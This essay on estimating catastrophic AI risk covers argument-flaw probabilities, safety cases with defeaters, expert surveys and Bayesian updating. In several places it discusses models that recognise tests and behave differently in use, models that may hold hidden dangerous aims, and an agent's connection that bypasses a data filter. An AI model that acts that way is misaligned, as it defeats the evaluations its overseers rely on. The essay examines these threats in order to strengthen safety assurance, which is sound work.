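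"Probing the Improbable" suggests estimating the chance that a risk argument is flawed by asking separately whether the background theory is adequate, whether the model built from it suits the problem, and whether the calculations are correct. If an assessor is 99.9% sure of the theory, 99% sure of the model if the theory is adequate, and 99.8% sure of the calculations, the argument has about a 1.3% chance of being flawed. For AI, the theory is probably the weakest of the three, because nobody has a well-tested theory of how training affects an AI system's aims.

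Ord and colleagues accept the objection that, in general, a mistake could just as easily make an estimate too high as too low, but when a claimed risk is close to zero, almost any other value is higher. Their point matters much less for large risks, because a mistake that adds one in 100,000 to a claimed risk of 10% makes no practical difference.

Another objection is that every argument might be flawed, so no risk could be shown to be small. They answer that a second, independent argument helps. If two arguments each have a 1% chance of being flawed, the chance that both are flawed is 1 in 10,000, and the total in the example falls to about 1.1 × 10⁻⁶. This calculation holds only if the arguments are independent. Two safety arguments that rely on the same tests of the same model could both be wrong because the model behaved differently when tested than it does in use.

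The least well-supported number in the formula is the risk if the argument is flawed. Changing it from 10⁻³ to 10⁻¹ raises the total risk almost a hundredfold, and no test of the argument can show which value is right. The formula is therefore more useful for identifying overconfident claims than for replacing them with reliable ones.

### Safety cases and the doubts about them

Many engineers present their evidence as a safety case, which is an argument that a system is safe enough for a stated use in a stated environment. Waymo does this before each release. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) says a safety case for an advanced model should contain the safety objectives, arguments that the model meets them, evidence for those arguments, and the scope within which the case holds.

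The simplest argument that a model is safe is that it isn't capable enough to cause a catastrophe. For more capable models, the developer would have to argue that safeguards will stop them, or that they won't use their capabilities to do harm. The last argument is the most vulnerable to undiscovered flaws, because the developer has to show that the model won't do harm even in situations nobody has tested.

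*Assurance 2.0* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2020) calls for each step of the argument to be deductive, meaning that if the supporting claims are true, the conclusion must be true. Suppose a developer claims that an agent can't send data outside the company because a filter blocks every address except those on a list, and the list contains only company addresses. This step isn't yet deductive, because the agent might have a connection that bypasses the filter. The developer has to add the claim that all traffic passes through the filter and find evidence for it. A false assumption of this kind, that the test machines had no internet access, contributed to Anthropic's 2026 incidents.

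If each step of the argument is deductive, the remaining doubt is about the claims the argument rests on. An assessor can add up the doubts about those claims, as with a formally proved program.

*Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (2025) applies Bloomfield and Rushby's approach to AI and asks reviewers to look for defeaters, which are reasons why a claim might be false. For example, a model might have behaved well in a test only because it recognised the test. The developer must refute the defeater, or change the argument or the system. Until then, the claim and everything that depends on it, including the conclusion that the system is safe, count as unsupported, and any probability attached to them is meaningless.

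This rule is stricter than Ord and colleagues' method, which would give the objection a probability and carry on. The two are compatible if developers use them for different doubts. A known objection needs an answer, and giving it a 1% probability would be an easy way to avoid the work. Developers can't answer a flaw that no reviewer has found, so they can only allow for it by leaving some probability for it. The stricter rule may be hard to follow, since safety teams at AI companies work under severe time pressure and have to choose which objections to tackle first.

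In *Where AI Assurance Might Go Wrong* (2025), Bloomfield and Rushby criticise AI safety frameworks for drawing the boundary of the system too narrowly and for not working out which risks are tolerable. They also argue that the frameworks' methods lack a theory that could justify the confidence a critical system needs, which is orders of magnitude higher than for everyday software. The 2026 incidents depended on network connections and instructions as well as on the model, which bears out their criticism of the boundary.

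A safety case doesn't have to cover every hazard or put a probability on each. Jackson and colleagues therefore see risk models as a source of evidence for safety cases, not as a rival method.

### Whether a number helps when experts supply most of it

The case for using rough numbers is strong when somebody has to make a decision anyway. *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023) compares AI with the space shuttle Challenger, which broke up in 1986 after engineers had warned against the launch. Those engineers, like people assessing AI risk, had no large statistical trials to rely on. The paper argues that when doing nothing is one of the choices, there is no alternative to imprecise and disputed probabilities from experts. A developer that releases a model accepts some risk whether or not it writes down a number. Koessler and colleagues add that setting a limit in advance makes it harder for a company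 to decide later that whatever risk it found is acceptable.

They also warn that a company with a risk limit may skew its estimates to meet it. This would be hard for outsiders to detect, because nobody can check experts' estimates of one in a million against experience. If a forecaster gives each of 100 events a 10% chance, others can check whether about ten of them happen. Checking estimates of one in a million this way would take millions of forecasts.

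Khlaaf rejects methods built for random hardware failures but still uses likelihoods in an example, rating the hazard that a language model produces biased text as "occasional", with a probability between 10⁻³ and 10⁻¹. People can observe events this frequent and correct the estimate. A budget for catastrophe involves probabilities far below that range.

*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, a survey of 272 experts, shows how hard expert estimates can be to use. Assuming business as usual, the experts put the chance of catastrophic harm within five years at 10% or more in 18 of 24 areas of risk. If those 18 areas were independent, the chance of at least one catastrophe would be at least 85%. The areas surely overlap, since one disaster could fall into several, but the separate estimates don't show by how much. Even with practical safeguards, the experts put the chance above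 5% in all 24 areas.

Experts' probability estimates are more useful when they can be revised. *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (2025) recommends treating these estimates as degrees of belief and updating them with Bayes' rule as evidence arrives. Suppose one assessor thinks there is a 1% chance that a model has a dangerous hidden aim, and another thinks 10%. A test that would detect such an aim 70% of the time, and never raises a false alarm, finds nothing. The first assessor's estimate falls to about 0.3% and the second's to about 3.2%. Both now think the model is less likely to have such an aim, and they know that the remaining difference, about a factor of ten, comes from their estimates before the test.

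In the same calculation, if the model can often recognise the test, so that the test would detect a hidden aim only 10% of the time, passing it lowers the first assessor's estimate only from 1% to 0.9%. It would therefore be worth finding out how often models recognise tests before running more tests.

To reach one in a million this way, the first assessor, starting from 1%, would need eight clean results from tests that each detect 70% of hidden aims. The tests would also have to miss such aims independently, but a model that recognised one test would probably recognise the others.
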